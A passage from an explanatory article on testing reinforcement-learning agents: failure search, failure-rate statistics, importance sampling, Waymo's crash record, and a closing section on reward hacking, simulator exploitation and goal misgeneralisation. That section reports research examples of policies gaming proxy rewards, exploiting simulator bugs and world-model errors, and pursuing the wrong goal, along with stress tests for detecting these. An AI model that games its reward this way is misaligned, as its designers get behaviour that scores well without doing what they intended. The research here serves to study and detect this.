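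Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven environments. The exception was Lunar Lander, in which a policy lands a spacecraft after an initial push. It was also the hardest case, with a failure rate of only about 0.5 per cent. The fuzzers did no better than random testing there, even though the failures were clustered, which should have helped them. Fuzzing may therefore help least with well-trained policies, whose rare failures testers most need help finding.

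### When random testing does better

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) chose four policies that failed in fewer than 0.3 per cent of random tests and counted how many tests each method needed to find a first failure. All the methods changed only the starting conditions. The table shows averages over 20 attempts.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
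|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Tests from a generative model | 658 | 836 | at least 96,192 | 4,008 |
| Prior random testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

MDPFuzz uses low rewards to guide its search, so its results depend on whether low rewards occur near failures. In Cart Pole, every successful run earned exactly 500 points, so the reward could not guide the search. In Lunar Lander, some safe starting conditions earned low rewards and drew the search away from the real failures. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, low rewards surrounded the failures. MDPFuzz found a failure there after 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 runs it needed for preparation.

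In prior random testing, the researchers' own method, the tester first says which starting conditions look hardest, such as a high initial speed. The program tests these early and spreads the remaining tests evenly by choosing whichever value is farthest from its nearest earlier test. For example, if a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the method tries 1 next, because it is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test, while 0.5 is only 0.2 away.

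The comparison somewhat favours this method, because it is the only one whose users supply knowledge about the task. In Mountain Car, the users guessed slightly wrong about where the failures were, and the method needed more tests than MDPFuzz. On the humanoid, its advantage over the quality-diversity search was not statistically significant. But the other methods did poorly against plain random testing, and that result doesn't depend on the users' knowledge.

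Testers can also choose starting conditions by learning from earlier tests. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) trains a model to predict the probability of failure from the starting state. The method first trains the model on a substitute agent, then updates it with each batch of results from the real agent and uses its predictions to choose the next tests.

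All these methods vary only the starting state, so they search far fewer possibilities than an adversary that acts at every step. Cart Pole has four starting values to vary and the humanoid has 47. These methods can find failures that take hundreds of steps to develop, but only if the starting state alone can cause them. A policy that fails only after a badly timed push in the middle of a run would pass these tests.

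### Finding different failures

Quality-diversity search sorts runs by the agent's behaviour and keeps the best example of each kind, to avoid finding the same failure repeatedly. In Lin's tests, however, it concentrated on small variations of failures it had already found. It found many failures in Cart Pole but missed an entire group of them, and adding more tests did not help much. Runs that differ in behaviour can evidently still have similar starting conditions.

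Gimitest, a testing tool by Gross and colleagues, lets testers add their own code to a reinforcement learning environment without rewriting it. Most environments have a reset function, which starts a run, and a step function, which carries out an action. Testers can insert code before and after each of these to change the starting state, alter an observation at any step and record everything that happens.

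The researchers used Gimitest to run three searches on a Lunar Lander policy. Fuzzing and an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the tests with the lowest rewards, each found particular clusters of failures. Random testing gave a better overall picture, showing that the policy was most likely to fail when something pushed the spacecraft down and to the right. A tester might reasonably start with random tests to find the dangerous regions, then use a guided search within each one. Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with external simulators such as CARLA.

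In adaptive stress testing, the simplest way to find different failures is to run separate searches from different starting points, as in the aircraft tests. The tester can also reward the adversary for moving away from known failures, as Corso's group did with simulated cars.

### Misleading distances and probabilities

Even a sensible miss distance can misdirect the search. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, but a near collision means coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Suppose one run ends with an aircraft 150 feet directly above the other, and another run ends with the two at the same altitude, 520 feet apart. The search would build on the first run because its aircraft are closer together, even though they are 50 feet short of a near collision and the second pair is only 20 feet short. A better measure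 would account for the different vertical and horizontal limits.

Errors in the probability model are harder to notice, because the search still produces failures that look convincing. In some of the near collisions, a pilot flew opposite to the instruction during the five-second delay before obeying it. Real pilots rarely do this. They also receive an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out, so Lee's group considered some of the sudden manoeuvres even less likely than in their model. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures caused by sensor errors.

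Some versions replace true probabilities with a substitute penalty. In the tests at the pedestrian crossing, the adversary loses $\log(1 + M)$ points at each step, where $M$ measures how far its disturbance is from the expected one. For a single normally distributed error, $M$ is the number of standard deviations. Ten errors of one standard deviation lose the adversary $10 \log 2 \approx 6.9$ points, while a single error of four standard deviations loses it $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. The adversary therefore scores better with the single large error, even though the ten small ones are about 20 times as likely. This penalty steers the search towards sudden, extreme disturbances and away from the slow accumulation of small ones, so the highest-ranked failure may not be the most likely.

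In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. Testers can check their results by repeating the search with different plausible models. A failure that appears under all of them deserves more attention than one that depends on a particular assumption about pedestrians.

### When a search finds nothing

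Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. The search kept finding more near collisions as computing time increased, so at least some of the shorter searches had stopped too early.

The generative model in Lin's comparison is a more extreme case. In Mountain Car, 19 of its 20 attempts found no failure in 100,000 tests, although random testing showed that the policy failed about once in every 1,800. The model kept producing similar tests in areas where the policy didn't fail. Someone using only this method could have reported that the policy passed 100,000 tests, even though its weakness was easy to find.

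Testers can check a search method by first running it on a policy with known failures. If the method misses them, finding no failures in a new policy means little. A method that finds them provides better evidence, but the new policy could still fail in a different way.

Koren and colleagues point out that if a search found the most likely failure path, that path's probability would be an upper limit on the probability of every other failure path. But this does not limit how often the policy fails overall. If the most likely failure path has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others are each half as likely, the policy fails about once in every 200 runs.

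## How many tests does it take to show that failures are rare?

A search such as adaptive stress testing can prove that a policy can fail, but it doesn't show how often. To estimate the failure rate, a tester has to know how common each tested condition is in normal use. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) calls the two tasks failure search and risk estimation.

### Tests without a failure

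Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent, because any higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

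The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent.

If each mile counts as a run, showing that a car fails less than once per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. Kalra and Paddock did this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) for deaths on US roads, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They arrived at 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

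These figures apply only to showing that a car is no worse than a benchmark. Estimating the rate itself takes longer, because the relative error after $k$ failures is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ at 95 per cent confidence. An estimate accurate to within 20 per cent needs 96 failures, which take longer to observe if the car is safer. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

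The calculation assumes that the test miles resemble later driving and that the car does not change, so strictly speaking every software update restarts the count. It also leaves out anything the developer knew about the car before the test. A researcher who contributed to the 2025 online discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the test driving adds to earlier confidence. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a car has a flaw that causes one crash per 100 million miles, and otherwise expect no crashes. After 100 million miles without a crash, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. If they had started at 50 per cent, the chance would still be about 27 per cent. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, since the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

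### Importance sampling

Most random tests are easy, so they reveal little about rare failures. Importance sampling runs the hard cases more often than they would normally occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate.

Suppose 1 per cent of starting conditions are hard, and the policy fails in 1 per cent of runs from hard starts and never fails from the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who knows which starts are hard can sample only those and weight each failure by 0.01.

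| | Random starts | Hard starts only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected failures | 1 | 100 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.01 |
| Estimated failure rate | 1 × 1 / 10,000 = 0.0001 | 100 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.0001 |

Both methods give the right answer on average, but the second needs about 100 runs per failure instead of 10,000. To collect the 96 failures needed for 20 per cent accuracy, a tester would need about 9,600 runs instead of 960,000.

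In general, let $p(x)$ be the normal probability of a start $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester samples it. With $C_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i$$

In the example, the tester samples each hard start 100 times as often as normal, so $p/q$ is 0.01.

### A kind of failure the sampler never visits

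The estimate is correct on average only if the tester samples every start that can lead to a failure. Suppose the tester has overlooked some starts that look easy but from which the policy fails half the time. If these make up one in 1,000 starts, they add 0.0005 to the failure rate, so the true rate is 0.0006, six times the estimate. More runs from the hard starts would make the tester more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

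A simple precaution is to draw half the starts at random from normal conditions. In 10,000 runs, the tester would then expect two or three failures of the second kind, each with a weight of 2, and the estimate would average 0.0006, the correct value. In 100 runs, the chance of seeing such a failure is only about 2.5 per cent, so the estimate would usually be too low, and occasionally more than 30 times too high. An estimator can therefore be unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, and still underestimate the failure rate most of the time.

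### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In practice, testers don't know in advance which starts are hard. Uesato's group at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the probability $f(x)$ that an agent would fail from start $x$. They tested it on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a given initial pose, and a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls on a track of a given shape. The pose and the track shape were the starts.

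The fully trained humanoid fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls to train a predictor would have taken far more than the 300,000 episodes used to train the agent. The researchers avoided running new episodes by using records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and fell more often. The predictor received each episode's starting conditions, the stage of training and, where relevant, how much randomness the agent was using to explore.

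To search for a failure, the program draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats. The researchers tested five agents in each task. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find a failure.

| | Random testing | With the predictor | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |

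For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the whole process was 61 times as fast. Testing the agent on 300,000 random episodes, as many as it was trained on, would still have had about a 6 per cent chance of finding no failure.

The researchers also tried replaying the starts from which the humanoid had fallen during training. This often worked, taking a median of 10,000 episodes. However, one agent had learned to handle all of those starts but was still vulnerable to others.

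### The square-root rule

For risk estimation, always running the most dangerous start would be a mistake, because it would miss the other failures. Uesato and colleagues proved that the estimate varies least when the tester samples starts in proportion to

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

If two starting states are equally common, but one has a 1 per cent risk of failure and the other a 0.01 per cent risk, the tester should run the first only 10 times as often, even though it is 100 times as dangerous. Sampling in proportion to the risk itself would leave few runs from the safer state, so each rare failure there would carry a large weight and sharply change the estimate.

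The program draws a start $x$ from normal conditions and accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure. This takes little compute because the program doesn't have to run the agent to decide. It then weights any failure by $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ and multiplies the result by the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over normal starts. If the predictor is inaccurate but never gives zero, the estimate remains unbiased but needs more runs to reach the same precision.

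The researchers counted an estimate as good enough if it was within a factor of three of the true rate. For the humanoid, reaching that accuracy 95 per cent of the time took 15,000 episodes with the predictor and 510,000 with random testing. For the driving agent, it took 750 with the predictor and 11,000 with random testing. These reductions of 34-fold and about 14-fold are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because the tester has to sample every important kind of failure to estimate the rate. To find the true rates for comparison, the researchers had to run 20 million random humanoid episodes and 5 million driving ones.

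Better estimates also help a developer choose among policies. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Do strong agents fail like weak ones?

The method assumes that the weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures, though the failure rates can be very different. If the final agent is 1,000 times safer from every start, the predictor will greatly overestimate the risk but still rank the starts correctly, which is enough for the search. But if the weaker agents fall from crouching positions and the final agent falls only from twisted ones, a tester who relies on the predictor will try the wrong starts.

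The assumption held for the humanoid and the car, but it may not hold in Go. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as it grew stronger, so a predictor trained on its early versions might have learned little about that weakness.

Uesato's group suggest two partial safeguards against failures that the predictor misses. One version of their predictor gives higher risks to unfamiliar starts, and a tester can run random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The random tests would catch a common failure that the predictor had missed, but they offer little protection against a very rare one, since a practical number of them would probably not find it either.

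### Accelerated driving tests

A car's trip depends on how it starts and on what other drivers do at every moment. Testers can apply importance sampling to these actions too by making other cars behave dangerously more often than real drivers do. If real drivers cut in at a certain moment 0.1 per cent of the time and simulated ones do so 10 per cent of the time, a crash that follows gets a weight of 0.01.

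Over a long trip, the weights for all the steps multiply. If each of 50 steps has a weight of either 0.9 or 1.1, the most heavily weighted trip counts more than 20,000 times as much as the least. A few heavily weighted trips can therefore dominate the estimate. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by letting the surrounding cars drive normally except at selected dangerous moments. They used reinforcement learning to decide when a car should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and discarded training data from moments when no crash was near, which removed 99.3 per cent of the steps in one experiment.

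In a simulation of 400 metres of two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million runs under normal conditions and about once in 300 with the trained traffic. After weighting, the two methods gave the same crash rate within the accuracy of the test and agreed on the types and severity of crashes. To reach the same precision, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs, while the accelerated method needed 91,000 on average.

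One version of the method trained on data from its own latest traffic instead of a fixed mixture of behaviour. Its simulated traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. A test can cause many crashes and still miss some of the ways a car can crash.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a similar method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They discovered that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault the developers then fixed. They also estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 simulated miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, random testing would have produced a crash about every 330 miles, and importance sampling saves the most tests for much safer cars. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated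 Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) had already found that importance sampling saved far more tests for crashes than for near misses, which are more common.

A fixed list of difficult scenarios cannot replace an accelerated test. *TeraSim* (2025) points out that a list does not show how often each scenario occurs in real traffic, so testers cannot convert the share of scenarios a car fails into crashes per mile. But accelerated tests, like adaptive stress testing, depend on an accurate model of how people drive.

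### Newer estimators

Recent work has focused on failures in several separate regions, like the two kinds in the example above. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable in such cases. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mixture of sampling distributions that adapts as results come in, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000. Road deaths are much rarer. At one per 100 million miles, about one 15-mile trip in 7 million would involve a death.

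*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses an approximate model to choose which cases to run in a simulator that needs much more computation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds a guarantee on how far an estimate from a limited number of samples is likely to be from the true value. Such guarantees do not make an estimate reliable if the sampler never reaches some of the failures.

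Testers have also begun to use guided sampling on commercial systems. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers used adaptive stress testing and a method based on diffusion models to find failures in a self-driving truck system where random testing had found none. They then looked for a pattern of sensor noise common to those failures, which could help engineers find the cause.

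### What Waymo's crash rate shows

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, have now driven far enough for some direct comparisons with people. An analysis that Waymo (2026) published in September covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the company's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is a reduction of 82 per cent, or 841 injury crashes over the full distance.

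With so many miles, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found fewer crashes, 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for people, over about 50 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for a significant result on deaths. This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's calculation that 275 million miles would be needed even if there were no deaths.

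An average can hide large differences between types of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below. The analysis also combines many software releases, so it describes the whole fleet's past performance better than that of the latest version.

Waymo's cars later failed in a way that these figures could not have revealed. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that similar incidents had occurred in May. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's freeway operations as an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused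 freeway driving in its other markets too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that the California halt was the state's second that year.

The injury analysis compares only crashes on surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents also caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted as injury crashes on any road. Even if one had injured a worker and Waymo had included it, the fleet's rate would have risen only from about 0.670 to 0.674 per million miles. The fleet's average was a poor guide to the risk for the people working in that closure.

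The three cars also show why it can be misleading to treat each mile as an independent test. Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so failures may come in groups. A million miles on familiar streets provide little evidence about how the cars will handle a new layout of cones. But the incidents don't contradict the 82 per cent reduction, and they don't show whether Waymo's cars crash more often than human drivers on freeways.

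### Random conditions and deliberate attackers

A failure rate averages the risk over the conditions a policy normally meets. An attacker chooses the conditions, so what matters is the worst one within reach:

$$\text{average rate} = \sum_x p(x) f(x) \qquad\qquad \text{attacker's success rate} = \max_x f(x)$$

A low average failure rate rules out a high risk only in common conditions. If an agent fails in 1 in 10,000 runs overall, it can fail at most 1 per cent of the time from a starting state that occurs in 1 per cent of runs. But it could fail every time from a state that occurs once in a million runs, and the average would barely change. Attackers can also create conditions that never occur in normal use, and the average doesn't measure the risk in those conditions.

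Shi and colleagues' walking robot did not fall in 1,000 standard push tests. That result put the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate at 0.3 per cent, yet the learned adversary made it fall every time.

Importance sampling does not close this gap, because its weights convert the results back into a failure rate for normal conditions, even though the simulated traffic or chosen starts may look like an attack. Uesato's group deliberately limited their search to starts that the agent would normally meet. They also proved that the quickest way to cause a failure within that range is to keep repeating the most dangerous start. An attacker who found a start with a 20 per cent risk of failure would need only five attempts on average, however low the policy's overall failure rate was.

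## How can testers find out whether a policy is gaming its reward?

A failure rate counts only the failures that somebody has defined. A policy can have a low failure rate and a high return without doing what its designers wanted, for any of three reasons:

- In reward hacking, the proxy reward that developers use for training favours behaviour that is bad by the true objective.
- In simulator exploitation, the policy relies on an error in the simulator, so its high return would disappear on a real machine.
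- In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the policy learns to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward during training.

A motorway junction gives a simple case of reward hacking, based on an experiment in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Suppose 15 cars are on the main road and 5 are waiting on a ramp, where a policy controls them. The designers want short journeys but reward average speed, which is easier to measure. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 cars slow to 22 metres a second. If the policy holds them on the ramp, the other 15 can drive at 30 metres a second, and the average is

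$$\frac{15 \times 30 + 5 \times 0}{20} = 22.5$$

The proxy reward is higher when the policy blocks the ramp, but the average journey takes longer. If the ramp cars merge, every driver takes about 45 seconds to cover the next kilometre. If the ramp cars instead wait five minutes and then drive at 30 metres a second, the average is about 108 seconds, including the wait.

The other two faults could occur at the same junction. If the simulator let cars overlap without crashing, a policy could learn to merge by driving through other cars at full speed. If the ramp always joined from the right during training, a policy driving on the main road might learn to make room for any car on its right, whether or not that car was merging.

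### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In symbols, there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Blocking the ramp and merging are such a pair.

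If all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy reward is provably unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies the same way the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same holds if only nearly optimal policies are allowed, or only nearly deterministic ones.

Their example of a cleaning robot helps explain why. The true reward is one point for each clean room out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. If the robot must clean each room either every day or never, the proxy is unhackable, because a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room on only some days. Cleaning only the attic, on 90 per cent of days, scores 0.9 on both measures. Cleaning the attic on 80 per cent of days and the kitchen every day scores 0.8 on the proxy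 but 1.8 on the true reward, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists except in a few degenerate cases. This is little help in practice because reinforcement learning usually searches a continuous range of policies.

A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a reference policy, such as one already in use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the strict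 definition but applies it to only two policies, the reference and the best policy under the repaired reward.

### Errors in a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what happens next and can stand in for a simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends Skalse's definition from rewards to world models. A world model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order to the real environment, even though the reward is correct. Over a continuous range of policies, the only unexploitable models are again those that rank every policy correctly and the trivial ones. Unlike with rewards, a useful unexploitable model may not exist even for a finite list of policies.

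The paper also gives a limit on how badly an imperfect model can mislead. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, in opposite directions, if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}$$

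The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. If $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the horizon is 10 steps and the limit is about 0.01, or 0.1 per cent of the highest possible return. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 extends the horizon to 1,000 steps and raises the limit to about 100, or 10 per cent of the highest possible return. A model that is accurate enough for a short task may therefore be unsafe for a long one. The proof covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and testers can rarely measure a model's largest error.

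### Five stress tests

Since theory rules out very few loopholes, testers have to look for them. Each of these tests suits a different fault.

| Stress test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score the policy with a measure kept out of training | Reward hacking that the proxy hides |
| Use larger networks or train for longer, and compare proxy and true scores | Reward hacking that appears only with more optimisation |
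| Change the physics, or switch to another simulator or real hardware | Simulator exploitation |
| Move a cue that always accompanied the reward | A wrong goal |
| Train an agent to maximise the gap between proxy and true scores | Loopholes that ordinary training has not yet found |

### More optimisation, worse results

Pan's group was the first to systematically study how optimisation pressure affects reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained policies of different sizes on each. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

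| Environment | Proxy rewards tested | True reward fell as networks grew | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin doses for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At the simulated junction, small networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed the problem.

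Training time and action precision also mattered, along with network size. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward while the proxy reward kept rising. Letting the traffic policy choose its acceleration more precisely also lowered the true reward, but left the proxy roughly unchanged.

A high correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward was not enough to prevent hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy and found that it was usually positive, even for policies that hacked the proxy. Checking the correlation on a weak policy is therefore a poor substitute for training a stronger one.

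Whether a result counts as hacking also depends on which reward the researchers choose as the true one. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was the expected cost, counting $1,350 for each emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer this lower-risk policy, even though it counts as hacking under the chosen true reward.

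The researchers also tried to detect hacking without the true reward, by measuring how much a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted small policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. One detector scored 89 per cent on the traffic bottleneck task but 45 per cent on the pandemic task, slightly worse than guessing. Every detector they reported scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

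### Assuming the worst about the true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let an adversary choose the true reward. It can pick any reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the reference policy. A new policy's true improvement over the reference is then at least

$$r P - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}$$

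Here $P$ is the policy's gain in average proxy reward, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the policy and the reference policy spend their time. Each reward is in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy.

Suppose $r = 0.8$ and $P = 1$. If $\chi^2 = 2$, the policy is better than the reference by at least $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. If it achieves the same proxy gain by behaving very differently from the reference, with $\chi^2 = 5$, the lower bound is $0.8 - 1.2 = -0.4$, and the policy may be worse than the reference.

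Across five environments, policies trained to maximise this limit had higher worst-case rewards than policies trained with the method from *Correlated Proxies*. But the limit applies only to policies that stay within the situations the reference policy encounters. In other situations, the adversary can make the true reward arbitrarily low, and a novel exploit may well involve those situations.

### Moving the coin

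A policy can pursue the wrong goal even if the reward is perfect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

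The agents could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong purpose. The researchers separately counted failures in which an agent died or got stuck, because those would show a lack of skill.

The test needs a control, because an agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5 per cent. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive.

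Langosco's group found other wrong goals in mazes. One agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent kept collecting keys it did not need.

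More varied training can fix the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level taught the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety, as agents trained with cheese in one corner kept using that location as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

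To run such a test, testers have to guess which cue the policy might be using. The CoinRun agents could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, and it took further experiments before the evidence favoured moving right. The cue is harder to guess when the policy's inputs are joint angles.

### A box that jumped into the robot's hand

Policies often find simulator errors without a tester's help. Some of Pan's Riverraid agents triggered a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level, which earned them a reward for surviving without shooting. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

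World models learn physics from recordings, so their errors can be stranger. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. All the reinforcement learning took place in a world model that predicted the robot's camera images, and another network scored those images. In one exploit, the policy raised the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the box moved toward the hand without being touched.

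The researchers ran these policies on the real robot and recorded what happened. They then trained the world model further on the recordings, trained the policy again and looked for new exploits. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. When they replayed the two exploits in the updated model, the box no longer moved without contact. The researchers also explored the world model themselves, using a headset and motion sensors, to find situations that it predicted badly.

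The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials. A policy trained in the same repaired model with proximal policy optimisation succeeded only once, but that method also learned less well in the model. So a policy trained in a repaired world model can still fail on the robot, and more training could uncover exploits that were not found in the seven rounds.

A world model's uncertainty estimates may not reveal its errors. In one study, a large and a small model each predicted 64 held-out runs eight times. The small model's predictions were less accurate, but they varied too little to reflect the size of their errors. In real trials of three tasks, policies trained only in the small model never succeeded.

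Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a learned simulator may be good enough for ranking finished policies but unsafe for training. A finished policy does not adapt to the simulator's errors, whereas training searches for them.

A policy that scores lower after a change of simulator or physics may be gaming its reward, or it may just be fragile. Testers can tell the two apart by replaying the run. If a robot hand reaches for a box's slippery handle and misses, that suggests the policy is fragile. If the hand never approaches the box, that suggests the policy is gaming its reward.

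### Training an agent to find the gap

The G1 policies found exploits while trying to earn reward. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose searching for them directly. An adversarial agent looks for the policy whose value in the simulator, $V_\pi(\hat{M})$, differs most from its value in reality, $V_\pi(M)$, and the simulator learns to reduce that difference:

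$$\min_{\hat{M}} \; \max_{\pi} \; \big| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \big|$$

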